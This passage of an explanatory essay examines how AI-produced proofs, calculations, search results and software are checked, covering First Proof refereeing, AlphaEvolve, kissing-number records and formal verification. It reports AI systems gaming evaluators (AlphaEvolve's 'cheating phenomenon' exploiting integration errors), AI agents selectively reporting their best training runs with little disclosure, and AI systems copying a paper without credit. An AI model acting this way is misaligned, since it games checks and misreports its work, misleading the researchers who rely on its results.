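An older, weaker version produced the last row, so the table exaggerates the effect of difficulty, but a prose verifier that works well on exercises can still miss many errors on open problems. Only 13 of the 63 correct Erdős answers addressed the question Erdős intended. The other 50 relied on an unintended reading that often made the problem trivial. A misstated Lean theorem has the same flaw, but a reader is more likely to notice it in prose.

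The total of six solved problems in the First Proof row counts the better of two attempts at each problem, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge using their own expertise to choose which attempt to submit as preferred. A user without that expertise would have faced 12 confidently worded proofs, three of which were inadequate.

Newer systems use prose checks for longer projects. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two such systems, Danus and Ansatz, which store intermediate results for reuse once a language model has reviewed them. This avoids proving the same lemma repeatedly, but if the reviewer accepts a false lemma, every result that depends on it becomes unreliable.

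### A second round with proper refereeing

The second round, which Abouzaid and colleagues ran between March and June, fixed the main weaknesses of the first. The organizers ran four publicly available systems themselves, gave the solutions random animal names, and assigned each solution to two or three referees. They also told referees to class the revision of an error or gap as minor only if they were so confident a competent mathematician could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. This test would probably have helped with Problem 8.

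Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, 3 needed major revisions and 19 failed. The best system, ProofCouncil, uses several models to write and criticize proofs, and it passed on six problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a cost of about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro, which solved four of the nine problems where the two can be compared.

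The 39 solutions cost about $9,100 in total model usage. About 30 specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade them, though no proof was longer than 12 pages. For short research proofs like these, the experts' time is probably already worth more than the computing, and the difference will grow as models get cheaper.

### Calculations with definite answers

A calculation that ends in a number is much easier to grade than a proof, provided that someone already knows the correct number. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Formulas are awkward to compare because physicists can write the same one in many equivalent ways, so the researchers specified values for the quantities involved and asked for a number. One problem is to calculate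 how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light in a material at two given axion masses, and the answer would be hard to guess.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions matched the model's answers in every case. The one problem it failed asked for an equation that would generate a given curve, and no system solved it.

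This is strong evidence that the model calculates at least as reliably as the experts. But the answer key may still contain errors, because the experts rechecked only the answers on which they and the model disagreed. If both had taken the same wrong formula from a paper, for instance, the error would have gone unnoticed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts regraded leading physics benchmarks, also found faulty answer keys.

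Checking a numerical answer also verifies less than checking a proof. It works well for catching misapplied formulas. Two weaker systems, for example, used five-dimensional equations in a four-dimensional black-hole problem and got the wrong result. But *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, cautions that a matching number doesn't by itself show that the analytical argument behind it is valid. Two mistakes can cancel, or an approximation can happen to work for the values in the question.

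### The nine-loop amplitude

In real research, the correct answer isn't known in advance, so physicists check whether a result has the properties the correct answer must have, and they compute it in more than one way. Claude's nine-loop calculation, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, is an ambitious example of this approach.

Physicists use formulas called scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a particular way. They usually build an amplitude up from successive corrections called loops, and the work grows exponentially with each one, so most calculations stop at two or three. But for the six-particle amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force, a group led by Lance Dixon of Stanford and the SLAC laboratory extended the calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

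In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), a post on the blog 4gravitons, Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on these amplitudes, named the nine-loop case as something that would make him worry about AI. It was a suitable test because researchers knew how to do it in principle but it was out of reach for other reasons, he explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). Within weeks two physicists at Anthropic had the answer. They gave Claude a single prompt describing the problem and afterwards asked only for a progress report every few hours, according to 张's *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (2026). One part of the answer expands to 30 billion terms, so nobody could check it by reading (新智元, *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题*, 2026).

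Claude used Dixon's "bootstrap" method, which starts with a family of candidate formulas and discards those that break a physical requirement. A toy version shows the idea. Suppose the answer must have the form

A = ax² + bxy + cy²,

with a, b and c unknown. If a symmetry says that swapping x and y changes nothing, then a = c. If A must vanish when x = y, then b = −2a. And if A must reduce to a simpler result, x², when y = 0, then a = 1. Only (x − y)² is left. Any further requirement, such as a known value at x = 3 and y = 1, is now a genuine check, because no unknown remains that could be adjusted to satisfy it.

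The requirements on real amplitudes are similar. Relabeling the particles in certain ways must leave the amplitude unchanged. In special limits, amplitudes "fall apart" into simpler ones, as Dixon (2026) puts it in a lecture, and physicists may already know these simpler amplitudes. Such tests can miss errors that disappear in the limits. In the toy example, adding xy(x − y)² to the answer would still satisfy the first three requirements, since the extra term is symmetric and vanishes when x = y and when y = 0. The restriction on the form of the answer rules the term out, so physicists also need good reason to trust that restriction.

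An independent calculation helps catch errors of this kind. Claude computed the amplitude by two separate routes, each costing one to two thousand dollars, and more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients agreed. Random slips are very unlikely to produce that agreement, but both routes could share a misconception because the same model carried them out. Dixon then verified the result separately, and the files are public, so little doubt remains. Most calculations in physics, though, have fewer exact symmetries and known limits to test against, and few have a specialist available who spent twelve years on the previous cases.

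### "Proof indigestion"

Proofs in prose have no check equivalent to matching 100,000 coefficients, so referees risk the "proof indigestion" that Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warned of. Google DeepMind quotes Luong as proposing to make automated verification standard, combining the certainty of Lean with the flexibility of natural language.

One could argue that routine formalization would remove the problem. If an AI system had to submit every proof in Lean, a step justified only "by standard arguments" would fail to compile until somebody supplied the arguments, and the invented theorem in the box problem would have been rejected for lack of a proof. Formalization is quickly becoming less laborious. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote an informal proof and Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, with a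 mathematician acting as verifier. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

Checking a proof in Lean largely solves the problem of gaps in the deduction, which take referees the most work to find. It works less well in fields whose basic objects haven't yet been defined in Lean, and someone must still read the formal statement. Lean also can't check whether a proof properly credits its sources. In the second First Proof round, three AI systems correctly solved a geometry problem by closely following a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, and at least two of them even used its labels. None properly acknowledged the paper. Referees accepted the mathematics but said that a journal would probably have immediately rejected a paper written this way.

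### Does anyone need to understand the proof?

Formalization could leave mathematicians with many proofs that are certainly correct but that nobody understands. Some mathematicians think such proofs lack much of what makes a proof valuable. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, and they read proofs largely to learn why a result holds and which ideas might work elsewhere. A First Proof referee complained that one correct solution followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Anyone extending that result would have to work out those underpinnings again.

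The opposing argument is that a theorem is useful even to people who can't follow its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and a correct proof of the hypothesis would make them all unconditional, even if no one could explain it. Mathematicians also routinely cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. A checked proof also gives people who want an explanation something definite to study. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system's Lean proof of one Erdős problem was hard to follow, so a mathematician produced a readable version with ChatGPT's help and checked it by hand.

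Both sides are right about different uses of a proof. A checked but opaque proof is good enough for a technical lemma, or for a theorem that other work needs only as an input. It is a poor substitute for an understandable proof when mathematicians want to learn its methods, as many do with the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and choose the next questions. That would be a reasonable division of labor if explanations kept pace with proofs, but people would also have to judge the explanations, because a compiler can't check whether they are good.

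## What can be discovered when a program scores every attempt?

In many mathematical problems, the goal is to find an object instead of a proof, such as the largest set of points with some property. A short program can measure how good a proposed object is, and a computer can run it millions of times without an expert reading the results. Two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), build a search around such a program, called an evaluator. They have broken records on problems that mathematicians had studied for decades, and confirming those records doesn't require trusting a language model.

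### How FunSearch works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) introduced FunSearch, whose best-known success concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, with coordinates that are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The card game SET is the four-dimensional version. Each of its 81 cards is a point, a winning triple is three points that add up in this way, and the largest collection without a winning triple has 20 cards. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

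FunSearch improved on this with a loop:

1. A person writes code that builds a cap set. The code goes through the points in some order and adds each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. A function called `priority` sets the order, and the search may change only this function.
2. The evaluator runs the code and counts the points in the resulting set.
3. A database stores the function together with its score.
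4. The system picks some of the better functions from the database and puts them in a prompt, and a language model writes a new variant.
5. The new function goes to the evaluator, and the loop repeats.

Most variants of the `priority` function are no improvement, but even a nonsensical one gives a valid, if small, cap set, because the fixed part of the code never completes a forbidden triple. Fawzi (2026), in *FunSearch*, calls the choice of this fixed part crucial. The search found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. A related construction raised the lower bound on the size of the biggest cap set in n dimensions, for large n, from about 2.217ⁿ to about 2.220ⁿ. The best upper bound, about 2.75ⁿ, comes from a proof published in 2017.

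In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) argue that the best mathematical objects often have a regular structure that a few lines of code can describe, while most mediocre ones don't. Searching through short programs therefore avoids many dead ends that a direct search for lists of points would explore.

### What AlphaEvolve added

FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) relaxed both limits. The system edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and can use around 100 hours of computing per evaluation, spread over many machines. It can also track several scores at once. Better models and more informative prompts cut the number of samples from millions to thousands.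 An optional "cascade" gives each new program easy tests first and runs the more demanding ones only if the early results are promising.

Georgiev and colleagues, who include Terence Tao, mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where each program in the population is itself a search procedure. Each program receives the best object found so far and has a time limit, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to a language model can launch a fast search through millions of candidates. For one problem, the model calls needed to beat the published record cost a few dollars. The evolved search programs are hard to interpret, but nobody has to understand them to check the objects they produce.

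### The records and how long they lasted

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. The standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4 matrices. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48. Checking it means expanding the 48 products algebraically and confirming that every term is correct, which amounts to 4,096 equations between known numbers. Because the algebra holds for any entries, the check covers all complex 4×4 matrices.

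Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues extended the test to 67 problems, some of them already solved, and reported the failures too. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

AI systems have already beaten many of the new records. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents compete on open problems and can see each other's best solutions. Between March and May 2026, agents set new records on 11 of the platform's 15 problems. Two other AI systems, TTT-Discover and SimpleTES, also beat some of AlphaEvolve's results.

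| Problem | Better is | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Best by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 1.5028609 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 0.9626 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 |
| Difference bases | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 2.6390 |

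The table omits some of the human help. On the second autocorrelation inequality, AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962, two researchers beat that with a different method, and AlphaEvolve then reached 0.961 only after a longer run. Another problem is to find the smallest difference basis, a set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve made no progress on this until researchers showed it code for a known construction. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

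Researchers outside Google can now run similar searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. AlphaEvolve itself became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026, according to an updated announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

### Checking 593 spheres

The kissing number of a space is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in the plane, as anyone can confirm with coins, and 12 in three dimensions. Two spheres that touch the central one don't overlap if the directions to their centers are at least 60° apart. An arrangement is therefore a list of directions, and a checker has to test whether every two of them are at least that far apart.

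If x and y are two directions, the cosine of the angle between them is x·y / (|x||y|), where x·y means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up. An angle of at least 60° means a cosine of at most 1/2. When x·y is positive, squaring both sides gives 4(x·y)² ≤ (x·x)(y·y), which contains no square roots. If all coordinates are whole numbers, a computer can test this without any rounding:

```python
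def dot(x, y):
    return sum(a * b for a, b in zip(x, y))

def is_valid(points):
    for i, x in enumerate(points):
        for y in points[:i]:
            d = dot(x, y)
            if d > 0 and 4 * d * d > dot(x, x) * dot(y, y):
                return False
    return True
```

In three dimensions, the 12 directions are the vectors with two entries of ±1 and one 0, such as (1, 1, 0). For (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), x·y = 1, so the test compares 4 × 1² = 4 with 2 × 2 = 4. These are equal, so the two spheres just touch. Adding (1, 1, 1) would fail the test because its dot product with (1, 1, 0) is 2, and 4 × 2² = 16 is more than 3 × 2 = 6.

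AlphaEvolve's arrangement in 11 dimensions has 593 directions, which form 593 × 592 / 2 = 175,528 pairs. A laptop can test them all in about a second. If every pair passes, the kissing number in 11 dimensions is proven to be at least 593.

No such test can show that 594 is impossible. A 594th sphere that doesn't fit into this arrangement might fit if the other 593 were moved, and there are infinitely many ways to move them. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years, then rose to 592, 593 and 594. According to Together AI, one of the organizations behind EinsteinArena, agents there had reached 604 by 11 April 2026. The best proven upper bound in Georgiev and colleagues' table is 868, so the true number could be anywhere from 604 to 868.

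Upper bounds usually need a proof. Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In four dimensions, listing 24 valid directions is easy, but ruling out 25 took a clever argument by Oleg Musin. Georgiev and colleagues write that they had no framework for using AlphaEvolve to find strong upper bounds. AI systems can find upper bounds by other means. The ten Lean-checked results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* include new ones for related packing problems.

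A scored search can help prove "for all" claims if somebody has worked out what form a certificate would take. For example, x² − 4x + 7 is never below 3, because it equals (x − 2)² + 3 and a square is never negative. Fawzi is using a FunSearch-style system to look for such sums of squares for much larger polynomials. A computer can check the resulting identity by expanding it, and the identity then holds for every value of x.

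### From almost valid to valid

Searches for sphere arrangements usually begin with decimal coordinates. AlphaEvolve's evaluator added up how far the spheres overlapped, and the goal of the search was to reduce this total to zero. In a record arrangement many spheres touch exactly, so rounding errors typically leave a tiny overlap. Georgiev and colleagues found that a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough for them to prove that an exact solution existed nearby.

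A small overlap generally isn't enough to establish that a valid arrangement exists. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) describes 842 directions in 12 dimensions, one more than the 841 known to be possible. The largest cosine between any two is 0.5009, an angle of about 59.94°, just under the required 60°. A checker with a tolerance of 0.001 would wrongly accept this as a new record, and its discoverers have not managed to turn it into a valid arrangement.

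On EinsteinArena, the agents reduced the overlap of their 594 spheres to around 10⁻⁵⁰. One agent then noticed that most of the products x·y were extremely close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. It rounded them to exactly these values, which gave a provably valid arrangement. The same method soon gave 600 spheres. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres all shared 496 directions, which suggested a hidden structure, and a search over a wider family of exact coordinates found an arrangement of 604.

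The number of pairs becomes a problem in higher dimensions. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, by Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reports new lower bounds for 19 different dimensions, found by an autonomous system called Qiushi Engine. About two months later, Kamenetsky (2026) built on one of their constructions in *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* and set records in all 13 dimensions. Kamenetsky's arrangements start from 52,416,000 directions, which form about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ pairs.

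A short argument covers all of those pairs. The directions are the shortest vectors of a lattice, a regular grid in which the difference of any two points is also a point. If x and y are different shortest vectors, x − y is also in the lattice, so it is at least as long as they are, and the angle between x and y is therefore at least 60°. Kamenetsky verified the results in exact integer arithmetic and distributes the certificates with the code.

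### The rank of an elliptic curve

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is one-sided in the same way. The rational points of an elliptic curve are the solutions in which x and y are fractions, and drawing lines through known points produces new ones. On y² = x³ + 17, for example, the tangent at (−2, 3) meets the curve again at (8, 23). The point (2, 5) is also on the curve, but no such steps lead to it from (−2, 3), so the two points are independent. The rank is the largest number of independent points, not counting points that lead to only finitely many others. The rank of this curve is at least 2.

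Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. Bischoff describes their prompt as relatively simple in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. By November, three curves of rank at least 32 were known. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the new curves rely on a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006.

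The certificate for a lower bound is a list of points. *Rank ≥ 32*, a page on the mathematician Andrej Dujella's website, lists 32 points for the curve that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li found. A checker first substitutes each point into the equation, which needs only exact arithmetic with long numbers. It then tests whether the points are independent by computing their regulator, which is zero if they are not. An approximate value is enough if it is much further from zero than the possible error. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* gives a regulator of about 5.5 × 10³⁹ for the rank-31 curve.

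Proving that the rank is exactly 32 would require ruling out a 33rd independent point, whose coordinates could be fractions of any length. In a post on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that the rank of the Elkies–Klagsbrun–Li curve is exactly 32 if two unproven conjectures hold, the generalized Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit. Li estimates that people have searched about 10¹⁹ curves, but Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three rank-32 curves, thinks that settling the question would take a new idea.

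### How searches exploit evaluators

A search that makes thousands of attempts to raise a score will often find any difference between what the evaluator measures and what its author wanted. The sphere checker above has two such loopholes. It doesn't check that each point has 11 coordinates, so the 841 directions in 12 dimensions would pass as an 11-dimensional record. It would also accept a million copies of the point (0, 0, ..., 0), because zero times anything is zero. The author could close both loopholes with two more lines of code, but would have to notice the loopholes first.

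Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" several times. In their first experiment, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimates and got an impossibly high score. As a simpler example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) is zero at every tested point and negative everywhere else, so it passes.

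The researchers fixed this by allowing only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals and so can be described by a finite list of heights. If the overlap between such a function and a shifted copy of itself is plotted against the shift, the graph consists of straight segments, so its maximum must be at one of the finitely many corners. An evaluator that tests every corner therefore finds the true maximum, and a program cannot improve its score by exploiting untested shifts.

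EinsteinArena uses several other safeguards. Its evaluators calculate with 30 to 80 digits where the standard 16 or so might let an invalid arrangement through, and they use exact arithmetic for whole numbers. A new leader must beat the old one by a minimum margin, so rounding differences can't change the ranking. Each evaluator's code is public, and the organizers revise it when agents expose a flaw. Publishing the code makes loopholes easier for agents to find, but it also lets anyone confirm or challenge a record, so it seems worthwhile on balance.

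Some scores can overstate a result because they are calculated from an upper bound. The Unitary Foundation's *QEC Challenge* ranks codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A code's score is kd²/n, where n is the number of physical qubits, k is the number of protected qubits, and the distance d is the size of the smallest undetectable error. Finding one undetectable error of size 76 proves that d is at most 76, but a smaller one may exist. One leading entry has n = 682, k = 182 and d ≤ 76, for a score of 1,541. If the true distance were 38, the score would be about 385. The site marks such distances as upper bounds, but the ranking can still favor codes whose weaknesses are just hard to find.

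If the coordinates of a valid sphere arrangement leak into a search, the arrangement is still valid, although the search did not discover it. But a program that is supposed to work for every n may only store the answers for the tested values, or rely on tricks that fail for other values. When Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper, it reproduced the paper's construction and slightly improved on it, using heuristics that happened to work well for small primes. Testing on values withheld from the search catches many of these failures. The researchers also found that programs generalized better when AlphaEvolve was shown earlier solutions only for small n.

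A claim about every n still needs a proof afterwards. For example, AlphaEvolve found a construction for the Kakeya problem in a three-dimensional space built from a prime p. The problem asks for the smallest set that contains a line in every direction. The construction appeared to work for every p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Google's Deep Think model derived a formula for the size of the set. The researchers compared this formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so the researchers had to check the proof by hand.

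### What a field needs, and why a top-scoring catalyst is only a lead

Fawzi lists three conditions for FunSearch to work well: the evaluator is fast and indicates how good an attempt is, solutions are hard to find, and a short program can describe one. The need for a graded score, which Wei also lists, is easy to overlook. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, counting the touching pairs would be a correct score, but it wouldn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Georgiev and colleagues got faster and better results with a score based on the distances between cylinders.

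Someone also has to turn the goal into code. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours per problem, because mathematical problems already have precise statements. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes other expert users of AlphaEvolve who worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions.

Computer engineering meets these conditions well because a computer can run a program and time it. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's system sped up one important operation in the Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. The system also simplified a circuit in one of Google's chips, and a separate check had to confirm that the circuit still worked correctly. Few automated research systems have a check this strong. Ding and colleagues examined 24 such systems, and none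 of those built on language models demonstrated an externally validated check inside its loop.

Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope, which excludes much of chemistry and biology. A chemist could get around this by using a simulator as the evaluator. The search would then propose catalysts (substances that speed up a reaction), and the simulator would estimate how active each one is. But the estimate is a proxy, used because the catalyst's real activity is too slow or costly to measure.

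Picking the highest score also favors candidates that the simulator scores too high. Suppose it scores 10,000 catalysts, and both its random errors and the real differences between the catalysts follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the winner will score about 5.4 points above the mean, but about half of that lead will be error. The sphere arrangements don't have this problem because their evaluator has no random error, so the number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether the successful one is valid.

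Real simulators also have systematic errors, and a search can drift towards candidates that those errors favour, just as AlphaEvolve drifted towards functions that its evaluator integrated badly. A simulator may also leave out whether anyone can make the material or whether it survives repeated use. Running a simulator faster doesn't make its scores more accurate. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of molecules about fourfold, so that its customers can screen candidates in days instead of months. They can examine many more molecules this way, but somebody still has to make the best candidates in a laboratory and measure them.

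## How well do tests check software and computer experiments?

AlphaEvolve's evaluators were reliable when a few lines of code could measure everything that mattered about a candidate. The purpose of most software is much harder to write down, so programmers usually run tests, which compare the program's output with the right answer on chosen inputs, and ask another person to review the code. Much more rarely, they prove that the program has some property on every input.

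### A function that passes its tests

The median of a list of numbers is the middle one after sorting or, if the list has an even length, the average of the middle two. This Python function is supposed to calculate it, and it passes all four tests:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]

assert median([7]) == 7
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
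assert median([9, 4, 1, 7, 4]) == 4
assert median([5, 5, 5, 5]) == 5
```

The function returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 10, but the median is 2.5. It never averages the two middle values, so on lists of even length it returns the higher one. The last test uses a list of even length but passes anyway because the two middle values are equal. Even a million more tests on lists of odd length would not reveal the error.

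A reviewer who knows what a median is could spot the mistake in seconds. In a research project, though, the code would run without an error message and produce plausible medians that are slightly too high. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists generated code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm among the typical failures of AI research systems.

### What maintainers think of patches that pass

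SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and the patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests. Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied how well passing the tests indicates that a patch is good enough to accept. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), they consulted four maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts.

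The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects and reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. Whitfill and colleagues therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

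The maintainers rejected some patches only for code quality, such as verbose writing or a disregard for the project's conventions, so the rejections don't mean that half of the patches were wrong. But they rejected others because they broke something else in the project or didn't fix the reported problem, and the tests had missed this. The maintainers also turned down about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, so human review is a noisy check too.

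The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had a single attempt with no feedback. Current agents probably write fewer bad patches, but that doesn't make the tests better at catching the ones that remain.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers who write a patch often write its tests to check their particular solution, so another valid solution may fail. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues.

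### Proofs for 123 libraries

A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records any that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many open-source libraries. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem went beyond testing. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 of these libraries.

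OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes converting existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. A fuzz test shows that the program did not fail on the inputs it received, while the specification requires this for every input of up to 64 MB. Fuzzing could not establish that, because even a 20-byte input can take more than 10⁴⁸ forms.

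EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error. Memory-safety errors occur when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and attackers often exploit them.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, but nobody has to read them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing such proofs is an ideal job for language models, because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. OpenNET also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

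Proofs about real software used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Such proofs clearly take far less work now, but most of Claude's proofs also establish less. The seL4 team proved that the code does what its specification describes, while most of Claude's proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash, so a library that passes could still return wrong answers every time. In one case, Claude came closer to the seL4 result by proving that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

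The proofs are also limited to the parts of a library that the fuzz tests call, and they rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors. A compiler produces different machine code for these, so the proofs don't carry over automatically. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a complete x86 program of a common type as it runs under Linux. Both projects prove properties of the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

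### Why the specification matters

Someone could prove in Rocq that the faulty median function never crashes on a non-empty list of numbers, but the function would still be wrong.

A more demanding specification doesn't necessarily help. Suppose it requires, as some textbook definitions of a median do, that at least half of the values are no larger than the result and at least half are no smaller. The function meets this specification on every non-empty list. For 1, 2, 3, 10, it returns 3, and three of the four values are no larger than 3 while two are no smaller. The proof would be valid, but a user who expected 2.5 would still get 3.

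There is a second gap when the proof is about a simplified model of the program rather than the program itself. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic employee who had Claude describe a software package in Lean and got 16 bug patches from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't show the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and the properties that somebody chose. They think the bottleneck is now writing specifications rather than writing proofs.

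Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but others report the same thing. When the company Succinct used Claude to verify a cryptographic proof, most of the human work was reviewing definitions and statements over dozens of rounds. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* warns that a full protocol can require people to check a thousand lines of Lean by hand, though this was still much easier than checking every argument in the original paper.

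Scientific software is often harder to specify than a library for reading files. Everyone agrees on what a valid XML file looks like. But researchers usually run a simulation because they don't know the answer, so they can test the simulation only on simplified cases with known solutions.

### What rerunning an experiment leaves out

Some research happens entirely on computers. In a typical machine-learning experiment, researchers train a model on one part of a dataset and measure its accuracy on another part, the test set. Anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can repeat this. A rerun can confirm that the code produces the reported number, but it doesn't show whether that number supports the paper's conclusions.

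Leakage, where information from the test set influences the model, is a common problem. Suppose a researcher has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 measurements of random noise per patient. The researcher picks the 100 measurements that best match the diagnoses of all 50 patients, and only then divides the patients into a training set and a test set. The model will typically score far above 50% on the test set, although there is nothing to learn. Rerunning the code gives the same score, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

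Selective reporting is even harder to see, because the code contains no evidence of it. Training involves random choices, so repeated runs of one method give different scores. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 20 runs will be about 0.9 points above the average. A researcher who reports only that run can present an ordinary method as an advance, and a rerun with the same random choices will reproduce the score. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, InnovationEval, in which AI agents did this. The agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely disclosed the selection, if at all. Without it, little of the claimed improvement remained.

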